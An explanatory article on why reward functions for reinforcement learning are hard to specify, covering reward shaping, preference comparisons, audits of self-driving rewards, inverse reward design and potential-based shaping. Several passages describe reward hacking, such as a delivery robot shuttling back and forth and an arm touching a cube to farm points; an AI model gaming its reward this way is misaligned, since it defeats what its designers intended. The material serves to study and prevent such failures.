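# Why reward functions are hard to write down, and how preference comparisons can replace them

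## Reward functions, scores and comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to make a number large. The number comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a value to each step of the system's behaviour. Somebody has to write this rule, but textbooks tend to treat it as already fixed when learning starts, and there is little advice on how to write it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the field's standard textbook has four paragraphs on designing a reward where no measure of performance exists beforehand. An alternative is to show a person two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and use a statistical model to infer a reward function from many such answers.

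### A robot with a parcel

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mailroom to desks along an office corridor. Its *state* is its situation at one moment, including where it is, how fast it is going, whether it holds a parcel, and where the people and furniture are. An *action* is what it does next, such as driving forward, turning, waiting or setting the parcel down. Training produces a *policy*, which is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete delivery, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory.

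Suppose the designer writes this reward function: every second costs 1 point, every bump costs 20, and handing over the parcel earns 100. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*. A careful run that takes 40 seconds and touches nothing has a return of 60. A hasty run that takes 30 seconds and clips a chair has a return of 50. In symbols,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{(s,\,a,\,s')\,\in\,\tau} R(s, a, s').$$

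Here $\tau$ is the trajectory and $R$ is the reward function. The sum is over the steps of the run. At each step, the robot is in state $s$, takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$. The formula includes $s'$ because whether the robot hit the chair depends on where it ended up.

The corridor differs from one morning to the next, so a single run says little about a policy. The usual measure is the expected return,

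$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G(\tau)],$$

the average of $G$ over the starting situations and over whatever chance enters along the way when the robot follows policy $\pi$. If a policy yields the careful run three times in four and the hasty one otherwise, $J$ is 57.5. Nobody can observe $J$ directly, but the mean return over many runs estimates it. Many systems also discount, which means that they multiply a reward $h$ steps ahead by $\gamma^h$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more.

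Other fields have their own names for these quantities. Control engineers and robot motion planners minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign flipped. Utility theorists call $G$ a utility, and researchers in evolutionary computation use *fitness* for something close to it. A choice of $J$ ranks every possible policy from worst to best, and if that ranking is wrong, a better learning algorithm only finds the wrong policy more reliably.

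### The wish, the metric and the training reward

In toy problems three things coincide that come apart almost everywhere else.

The designer's wishes are the least precise of them. Parcels should arrive, nobody should get hurt, people in the corridor should not feel chased, and the walls should stay unscuffed. The designer has never put most of these wishes into words, and some of them come from other people who use the building.

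The *task metric* is the measure the designer uses to judge success, such as the share of parcels that arrive within two minutes and without a collision. Anyone can compute it, but it already omits whether people feel chased.

The training reward is what the learning algorithm receives, and it may deliberately differ from the metric. A robot that starts by moving at random might never reach a desk, so it would never earn the 100 points and would have nothing to learn from. The designer therefore adds a reward for helpful intermediate behaviour, say 3 points for every metre towards the desk. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can backfire. If the robot moves at a metre a second and the desk is 40 metres away, a clean delivery earns 180 points. But a robot that shuttles back and forth gains 2 points for each second forward and loses 1 for each second back, so after ten minutes it has 300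 points and has delivered nothing. Earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not want is called *reward hacking*.

An easy fix in this example is to subtract 3 points for every metre of retreat as well, so that shuttling no longer raises the total reward. Some forms of shaping provably leave the set of best policies unchanged, a guarantee called policy invariance. More generally, Knox and colleagues summarise the textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and they recommend keeping the shaping separate from the true reward so that designers can report both returns.

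The training reward can differ from the metric, and the metric can differ from what people want. Careful shaping reduces only the first difference. A person who watches two runs and says which was better can draw on wishes that nobody has put into either formula.

### One pair of runs, judged two ways

A reward function is a *global criterion*, a rule that must give the right value or ordering for every case in the task. This requirement is demanding. For example, if the delivery robot drives at full speed between two people who are talking, passes close to both without touching either, and arrives after 25 seconds, its return under the original reward is 75, well above the careful run's 60. The designer's weights ordered the careful and hasty runs sensibly, but they fail on this run, which the designer had not pictured.

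A *local judgement* concerns only the few cases in front of the judge. It can be a *score* or a *comparison*. For example, someone who watches the careful run and the hasty run might score them 7 and 5 out of ten, or compare them and say that the careful run was better.

The scores give the same preference as the comparison, but they also put the gap at two points and rate the careful run equal to every other run that has received or will receive a 7. Although a score is about one item, it is useful only if the judge's 7 means the same on Monday as on Friday, and the same as a colleague's 7. The comparison doesn't require this consistency.

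It also pins down much less. Write $w_{\text{time}}$ for the cost of a second and $w_{\text{bump}}$ for the cost of a bump. Both runs delivered the parcel, so a judge who cares only about time and bumps and prefers the careful run has revealed that

$$40\,w_{\text{time}} < 30\,w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{bump}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w_{\text{bump}} > 10\,w_{\text{time}}.$$

If someone says a bump is worse than ten lost seconds, it could be as bad as eleven lost seconds or a thousand. The designer who writes the reward has to pick an exact figure, in this case twenty, which then applies to every run the robot will ever make. One comparison settles the order of a single pair of runs, while a reward function settles the order of all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 recorded runs with different returns.

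Comparisons are proposed as a replacement for written rewards because a written reward must be right everywhere, while a comparison only has to be right about one pair. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) requires an expert to know only which of two behaviours is better able to reach the goal. The expert need not know how to solve the task or be able to demonstrate it.

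Whether comparisons save effort in practice has to be tested. Each answer carries so little information that the judge may need to give too many for the method to save any work. The judge may also be unable to say which of two runs is better without first settling the same trade-offs that a written reward function would have fixed. And the model fitted to the answers is itself a reward function. Training applies it to runs that no judge has compared, and it has to be right on those runs too, just as a handwritten formula would.

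### From cost functions to preferences

The practice of writing down an objective comes from control engineering. Sutton and Barto, in the history chapter of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), date the term "optimal control" to the late 1950s, when it meant designing a controller to minimise or maximise some measure of a system's behaviour over time. The engineer chose a formula for this measure, such as the energy a machine uses. Richard Bellman and others developed one approach in the mid-1950s by extending a nineteenth-century theory of Hamilton and Jacobi. Not every control problem needed a written objective. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, distinguish optimal control from regulation and tracking, where the engineer provides a reference path that the system must stay close to.

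Bellman's methods calculated solutions rather than learning them. Chris Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that the algorithms he read about assumed complete knowledge of the decision problem, and that he began to wonder about a small animal living inside such a problem, seeing one state at a time. The word "reward" came from the psychology of animal learning, according to Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By the late 1980s, work on control and trial-and-error learning had merged into the modern field. The learner no longer needed a full description of its world, but someone still had to supply the reward, which is easy in backgammon because the rules determine who won.

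The study of comparisons began much earlier, in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, working in Chicago, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that a judge who compares the same two specimens on different occasions will sometimes reverse the verdict. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between specimens. The more consistently judges prefer one specimen, the farther apart the two are on his scale, and an even split puts them at the same point. In the simplest version of his law, a specimen that wins 76 per cent of the time is about one unit above the other, where a unit is the spread in how a single specimen strikes the judge from one occasion to the next.

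Thurstone called the resulting scale an artificial construct, which the judgements define rather than uncover. His first requirement was that the experimenter specify the quality the judge is to compare, such as weight, greyness or excellence. Both points also apply to later work.

The Bradley–Terry model, which machine learning adopted, makes the probability of preferring one item over another depend on the difference between their hidden values. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley was interested in taste testing, where, as he recalled in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), there is no natural measuring scale and the tasters' senses tire. *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and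 Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) notes that in a paired comparison the taster makes a purely qualitative decision about two samples.

In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each taster judged every pair of diets five times. With the first taster, diet 1 won one of its ten comparisons and the other diets won seven each. With the second, diet 1 won seven, diet 2 won five and diet 3 won three. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 made the diets look about equal. The test statistic for a difference between the diets was only 1.07, while the one for disagreement between the tasters was 8.50, above the usual threshold of 5.99. Each taster had fairly clear preferences, but adding them together nearly erased them. Anyone who builds an objective from several people's comparisons runs the same risk.

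Comparisons met reinforcement learning around 2011. The motive of Akrour and colleagues was swarm robotics, where the goal describes the swarm as a whole and nobody knows what reward a single robot should get. A human expert cannot very well demonstrate the behaviour of one robot in a swarm either. Their method runs in a loop:

1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks it against earlier ones.
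3. The program fits an estimate of the return to the rankings.
4. The robot uses the estimate, together with a bonus for novelty, to find the next policy to demonstrate.

They thought a usable method could ask for at most a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings. A year later, the same group's *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the program choose demonstrations by how useful the expert's answer was likely to be. A couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment.

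In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues presented what they called a first step towards integrating preference learning with reinforcement learning. Their preferences ranked single actions, and the program derived them from a known reward, without an expert. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli hid the reward from the learner and used it only as a metric for grading the finished policies. The learner was trained on comparisons between two short runs from the same starting state. The runs lasted ten steps in most tasks and a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulator. The "expert" comparing them was a program that was given a good policy and preferred whichever run looked more like it, with some random error. The good results on four benchmark problems therefore support the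 statistical method, but they don't show that people find such comparisons easy.

These methods remained a specialty until 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short clips to train deep neural networks. The approach then spread to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert describes it as suited to domains where designing a reward function is hard, and gives the example of asking two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can say which poem is better, but there is no right answer to check that judgment against. The same reader may also prefer the other poem a week later, whereas a control engineer's cost function always returned the same number for the same state and action.

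## Why one criterion for every case is costly to state

A cost function that always gives the same behavior the same number is convenient to use, and for some tasks it is easy to obtain. Video games already have a score. Knox and colleagues point out that programs that trade stocks or plan tax collection can learn from the money they bring in. Automatic checkers can grade some kinds of machine-written work. In these tasks, someone has already decided what counts and how much, so the designer can copy that decision.

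When the criterion isn't already settled, the designer has to find every attribute of behaviour that matters, decide how to measure each one, set how much of one to trade for another, decide whose interests count, and make the result hold in situations nobody has examined. Research on self-driving cars has documented these difficulties in unusual detail.

### Attributes that nobody lists

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a reward function for driving might need: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last alone includes effects on cyclists, pedestrians, whoever maintains the road, and the climate.

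People make incomplete lists of this kind even for their own decisions. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked participants in three studies to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. The participants left out nearly half the objectives they later identified as relevant, and considered the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had thought of. A case study at a high-tech firm gave the same result. An engineering team has more time than the participants in an experiment, but it is also guessing at other people's objectives, so it may not do much better.

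Designers usually build a reward by measuring each attribute, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the products. The return of a run $\tau$ is then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, f_i(\tau),$$

where $f_i(\tau)$ is the amount of attribute $i$ in the run and $w_i$ is its weight. Leaving an attribute out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the omission counts as indifference. The delivery robot's reward has no term for closeness to people, which is why the dash between two people scored so well.

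In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. They derive the exact conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Intuitively, once resources run short, each further gain on an included attribute requires a loss on an omitted one. The result concerns optimisation without end, so a weak optimiser might do little harm with the same objective. Letting the person update the objective over time can also lead to better outcomes.

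*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designer to someone drafting a contract, who also can't fully translate their goals into enforceable terms. Such gaps are still easy to find in driving research. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) list nine papers whose rewards leave out comfort entirely, and report that the rewards they reviewed consistently overlooked fuel efficiency and other economic matters.

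### From an attribute to a number

Even if the designer has a full list, progress is hard to measure well, though it looks like the easiest item. Knox and colleagues tried dividing the distance covered by the length of the route. By this measure, a car that always stops exactly halfway earns 0.5 on every trip. A car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off also averages 0.5, but the researchers would rather use it for their own commutes. A better measure would have to reflect what each drop-off point is worth to the passenger, which depends on whether the passenger is going to the drug store for urgent medicine or for a snack.

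Obedience to the law is harder to specify. Penalties include fines, hours spent with police and courts, and sometimes prison time, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. The designer also needs the traffic code of every region where the car will drive. Surveying passengers about comfort after every ride would be a nuisance, and self-reports are biased. A passenger may be frightened when the driver brakes late, even if the stop is safe. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the prevailing industry standard for comfort measures vibrations that affect the passenger's spine.

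Even collisions are hard to measure simply. Many published reward functions subtract the same amount for every collision, so a scrape at walking pace is penalized as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. In a simulator, the penalty can be scaled to the measured damage, but a real car has no such measurement.

### Rates of exchange

To add the attributes together, the designer needs weights. Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed simply summed the terms, so the units determine the weights. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined added the car's speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second and subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so the collision penalty cancels only a sixth of a second of driving. If the designers had measured speed in metres per second, the same penalty would have cancelled 3.6 times as much driving.

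Money is one possible common unit. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how many outcomes of driving can be expressed in money, though they knew of no reward function for driving that used monetary values.

Whatever the unit, it is hard to tell from looking at a weight whether it is reasonable. Knox and colleagues therefore use a test from utility theory that converts weights into something a person can assess. It needs three outcomes: one available for certain, and the good and bad results of a gamble. For a car these are staying parked, arriving safely, and crashing halfway. If the reward ranks parking between the other two, there is some probability $p$ of arriving safely at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as parking:

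$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

This $p$ is the indifference point. With any better odds than that, driving has the higher expected return.

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 20 points for a crash. On a 10 km trip, a safe arrival returns 10, a crash halfway returns $5 - 20 = -15$, and staying parked returns 0. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking have the same expected return when $10p - 15(1-p) = 0$. This gives $p = 0.6$, or 1.5 safe trips for every crash. The car covers 15 km on the safe trips and 5 km on the trip with the crash, so a car that crashes once every 20 km on average has the same expected return as one that stays parked.

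With this reward, the penalty always equals the distance in kilometres. A penalty of 20 corresponds to one crash per 20 km, so a designer who will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million. The penalty of 20 was too small by a factor of 50,000, though it looked heavy next to 1 point per kilometre.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published work. Their audit first circulated in 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2023. The rewards in it come from papers published between 2017 and 2020, so it describes the practice of those years. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. This took a good deal of correspondence, because only one of the ten had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. They could do the calculation for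 nine of the ten rewards, but not for the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in that task.

Knox and colleagues assumed that anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that ends in a crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive a higher return. The first three rows below are among those seven, and the last row is one of the two that ranked parking higher.

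| Main terms of the reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of progress; minus 0.00002 for total collision damage | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Speed in km/h every tenth of a second; minus 100 for hitting a vehicle | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Up to 1 every tenth of a second for holding the desired speed; minus 1 for a crash | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| 1 for arriving; minus 10 for a collision; minus 0.01 every fifth of a second | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |

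The rows use different scales, so only the order within each row matters. In the first row, wrecking the car counts as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

The two rewards that passed this comparison still tolerated too many crashes. The one in the last row, for turning at an intersection, makes the turn worth attempting as long as the car crashes less than about once in six tries, or once per 110 metres. The stricter of the two had its indifference point at about one crash per kilometre. As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk teenager by multiplying the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that would have been worth sending out.

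For these calculations, the auditors ignored discounting and usually assumed a route length of 1 km when a paper did not give one. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The auditors expect that other assumptions would change the figures but not the pattern, which seems right given the size of the gaps.

Small penalties can also be defended on the grounds that an untrained policy crashes constantly, and if every crash loses it a million points, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, someone has to work out the true value. All eight teams that described their design process had instead adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

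In the audit, one preference between two drives was enough to show that seven rewards were wrong, and nobody had to write a better formula first. That preference was not enough to show that the other two were wrong. For those, the auditors needed a number for how much risk people accept.

### Whose weights

A passenger who is late for a flight and a cyclist in the next lane would not choose the same penalty for a crash. Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the people with a stake in how a car drives. The weight each deserves may differ between regions, between manufacturers, and even between contexts for the same car. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward matches these people's interests. Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards and found none that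 adapted to the driving context.

The usual way to combine interests is to take a weighted sum. A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi supports this. It assumes that each person and the group rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a counterpart for reinforcement learning. When each objective has its own reward, a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of their rewards.

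This rules out some ordinary ideas of fairness. Suppose the delivery robot has three policies. One gives the office staff an expected return of 10 and the cleaners 0, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives each group 4. Someone who wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible will pick the compromise. With positive weights $a$ and $b$ on the two groups, the compromise is worth $4a + 4b$. The other two policies are worth $10a$ and $10b$, and the larger of these is at least $5a + 5b$, so no choice of weights makes the compromise the best policy.

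The same theorem is also a problem for strict priorities, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. Special-purpose algorithms can pursue such priorities without combining the objectives into one reward. One driving paper in the 2024 review took this approach, but it required a hand-tuned threshold for each objective.

### Cases that nobody has examined

The weights must also work in situations the designer has never considered. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes how an engineer usually picks some representative traffic scenarios and finds a reward that works in all of them. Test drives then reveal a scenario where the reward produces bad driving, the engineer revises it, and the cycle repeats, sometimes after the car is on the road. The paper's method searches for scenarios that would reveal the most about the intended reward, which tend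 to be ones where the current version fails, and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified lane-merging task, this improved the car's behaviour more quickly.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later comes to lava, which Alice never thought about. The value her reward gives lava is therefore accidental, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

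The inference assumes that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the environment they are looking at. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote, $M$ her training environment, and $\tau_M(\tilde{w})$ the run that those weights produce there. If her true weights were $w$, the probability that she would write $\tilde{w}$ is, in a simple version of the model,

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G_w(\tau_M(\tilde{w}))\big)}{Z_M(w)}.$$

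Here $G_w$ is the return under the true weights, and $\beta$ measures how competent Alice is as a designer. The divisor $Z_M(w)$ sums the numerator over all the weights she might have written, so that the probabilities total 1. We can then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each candidate $w$ given the weights she wrote.

One candidate might penalize lava while another ignores it. The training environment has no lava, so both candidates give any run there the same return, and Alice's reward cannot make either more probable. In a new environment, a shortcut over lava might return 90 if lava is harmless and −900 if it isn't, while a detour returns 80 in both cases. A robot that plans for the worst plausible candidate takes the detour.

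In simulated grid worlds, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to reason from terrain that the classifier had already sorted, so it was harder for it to tell where the reward was uncertain. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Alice was simulated, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people.

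### One environment at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, brought in real people. They suspected that much of the labour of reward design comes from making one set of weights work everywhere, since a change that corrects the robot in one environment often breaks its behaviour in another. They let people write separate weights $\tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N$ for environments $M_1, \dots, M_N$, and combined them by multiplying the probabilities from inverse reward design:

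$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, M_i).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of each candidate $w$ before anyone has written a reward function. A corridor with chairs but no people provides evidence about how the designer trades bumps against time, but not about the weight on closeness to people. A crowded lobby without furniture can supply that weight. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

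In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights on different kinds of terrain in five grid maps. Each person set one group of weights for all five maps together and a separate group for each map. In the second study, 60 people did the same with four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. The researchers measured regret, the true reward a robot loses compared with the best possible plan, in environments outside the training set. Averaged over the two studies, setting weights separately for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret. People rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use.

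Some of this gain might have come from the statistical inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to the rewards that people had designed for all environments at once. This helped in the grid maps, but designing rewards separately still led to significantly lower regret.

The advantage was smaller in follow-up studies with more varied grid maps, where separate design took 25.7 per cent less time and led to 43.6 per cent less regret on average. It largely disappeared when every map contained all five kinds of terrain, because each map then required all the trade-offs at once. It also disappeared when each map had only two kinds, which made the trade-offs trivial. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

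The researchers needed a known true reward to grade against, so they showed participants the desired route and asked for weights that would reproduce it. They also supplied the list of features. Because participants did not have to decide what they wanted, the studies isolate the difficulty of making one set of weights fit several cases, which was substantial even with five small maps. People wrote numbers in both conditions and made no comparisons, so the gain came from judging one case at a time. Replacing a written reward with comparisons changes both how many cases a person judges at once and the form of the judgement.

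### Preferences that no reward can express

Combining separate rewards works only if some single reward suits every environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such a reward may not exist. They studied Markov rewards, the standard kind, in which the reward for a step depends only on that step.

To see the difficulty, suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions on every round and can keep left or right at each. People in the building do not mind which side it uses, provided it uses the same side at both. Left-left and right-right are therefore good policies, and the two mixed policies are bad. Let the rewards at the first junction be $a_L$ and $a_R$, and those at the second $b_L$ and $b_R$. Left-left must beat left-right, so

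$$a_L + b_L > a_L + b_R, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b_L > b_R.$$

Right-right must also beat right-left, which requires $b_R > b_L$. The two conditions contradict each other, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, a grid world in which the task is always to move in the same direction. A designer could avoid the contradiction by including the robot's previous choice in its state, but would have to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

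Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no such reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward whenever one exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the task.

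A designer who cares only about the best policy avoids this problem. Skalse and Abate show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. But training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, a designer could list every spot from which the robot cannot get back and penalise those spots, but the list would be wrong in the next building.

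A person who watches two rounds of the corridor can easily prefer the one where the robot kept to the same side. But Skalse and Abate point out that most algorithms that learn rewards from human judgements fit a Markov reward. If the robot's state leaves out its previous choice, such an algorithm cannot represent this preference, however many comparisons people provide.

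## How rewards are written for robots, and how they go wrong

Designers usually discover that a reward function is wrong by training a policy with it and watching the robot. When the robot does something foolish, they change the reward and train again. For example, someone who sees the delivery robot ramming chairs might raise the penalty for a bump from 20 points to 50. Researchers call this loop iterative reward design. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), they also call it "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the procedure that improves a neural network in many small steps.

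The driving teams in the audit designed their rewards by trial and error, which is common practice. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written. Seven had caught their agent (a system that learns to act) exploiting a loophole and had changed the reward to close it. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many researchers never have to design a reward because they test their algorithms on benchmarks that come with one.

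### Why success alone is hard to learn from

The obvious first reward to try is the task metric itself, such as 1 point for a delivered parcel and 0 for anything else. This needs no weights, and a robot can't collect points by shuttling back and forth. But a robot that starts out moving at random may never earn the point. If a delivery takes ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, the robot succeeds about once in $4^{10}$ attempts, or roughly one in a million. Until then every attempt scores 0, whether the robot stops a metre from the desk or never leaves the mailroom.

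A reward like this, which is zero almost everywhere, is called *sparse*. Designers usually replace it with a *dense* reward, which gives some points on most steps. For a robot arm that has to lift a cube, they might reward closeness to the cube, then contact with it, then the cube's height.

The extra points can change which behaviour scores highest, as they did for the delivery robot that shuttled back and forth. If an arm earns 1 point for each step it touches the cube, and 50 points for lifting it, which ends the run, then touching the cube for 200 steps earns more than lifting it right away.

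### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

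$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a run of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential in the middle of the run is added when the robot arrives in a state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. The policy does not affect the starting state $s_0$, so the first potential is the same for every policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the last term vanishes if the run goes on indefinitely, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the best.

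For the delivery robot, let the potential be −3 points for every metre between the robot and the desk, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. At 40 metres the potential is −120. Moving a metre closer earns $0.99 \times (-117) + 120 = 4.17$ points, and moving a metre away loses 1.77. The robot therefore gets a useful signal on its first step, before it delivers anything.

A robot that stands still at 40 metres earns 1.2 points a step, and with discounting it collects $1.2 / (1 - 0.99) = 120$ points in total if it stands there forever. A robot that drives to the desk and stays there also collects 120 points from the shaping, plus the reward for the delivery, so standing still is not a loophole. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops, where individual steps can earn positive shaping rewards but no policy can raise its return by going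 around.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result, that any addition to the reward not based on a potential may change the best policy in some environment, unless it only rescales the whole reward. A designer therefore has to either use a potential or know enough about the environment to show that another bonus is safe.

The guarantee can easily fail. If training cuts every run off after a minute, the term $\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, and the robot gains by being near the desk when time runs out. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends removes this term. Specialists have also made mistakes when extending the method. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into potential form, and that in 2022 Behboudian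 and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

A potential may also fail to speed up learning. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the benefit depends on the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is and on the rewards it already receives. Adding a constant to every potential can change how fast the agent learns. The guarantee also preserves any mistakes in the original reward. If the delivery robot's reward favours dashing between two people, a well-designed potential will help the robot learn to do so sooner.

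### 5,196 rewards for one small task

Booth and colleagues studied ordinary trial and error in a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a square grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls across some routes. At each step it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. An agent that is not thirsty has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, goes for a drink, and comes back.

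A reward function in this world is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. The metric gives 0 to both hungry states and 1 to both fed states. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and dropped the combinations that obviously favour the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return each action will lead to. Then they ranked the reward functions by the total number of steps the agents spent fed during training.

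They repeated this with the same algorithm but changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates. The resulting rankings barely agreed. Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and the highest value in the four comparisons was 0.12. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.12 means that the two settings ordered 56% of reward pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

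With only ten agents per reward, the rankings would differ somewhat by chance even if the settings made no difference. Chance can't explain the largest gaps, because Booth and colleagues checked those with 1,000 further trials. Under one reward, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent about seven times as many steps fed as those with a discount factor of 0.99.

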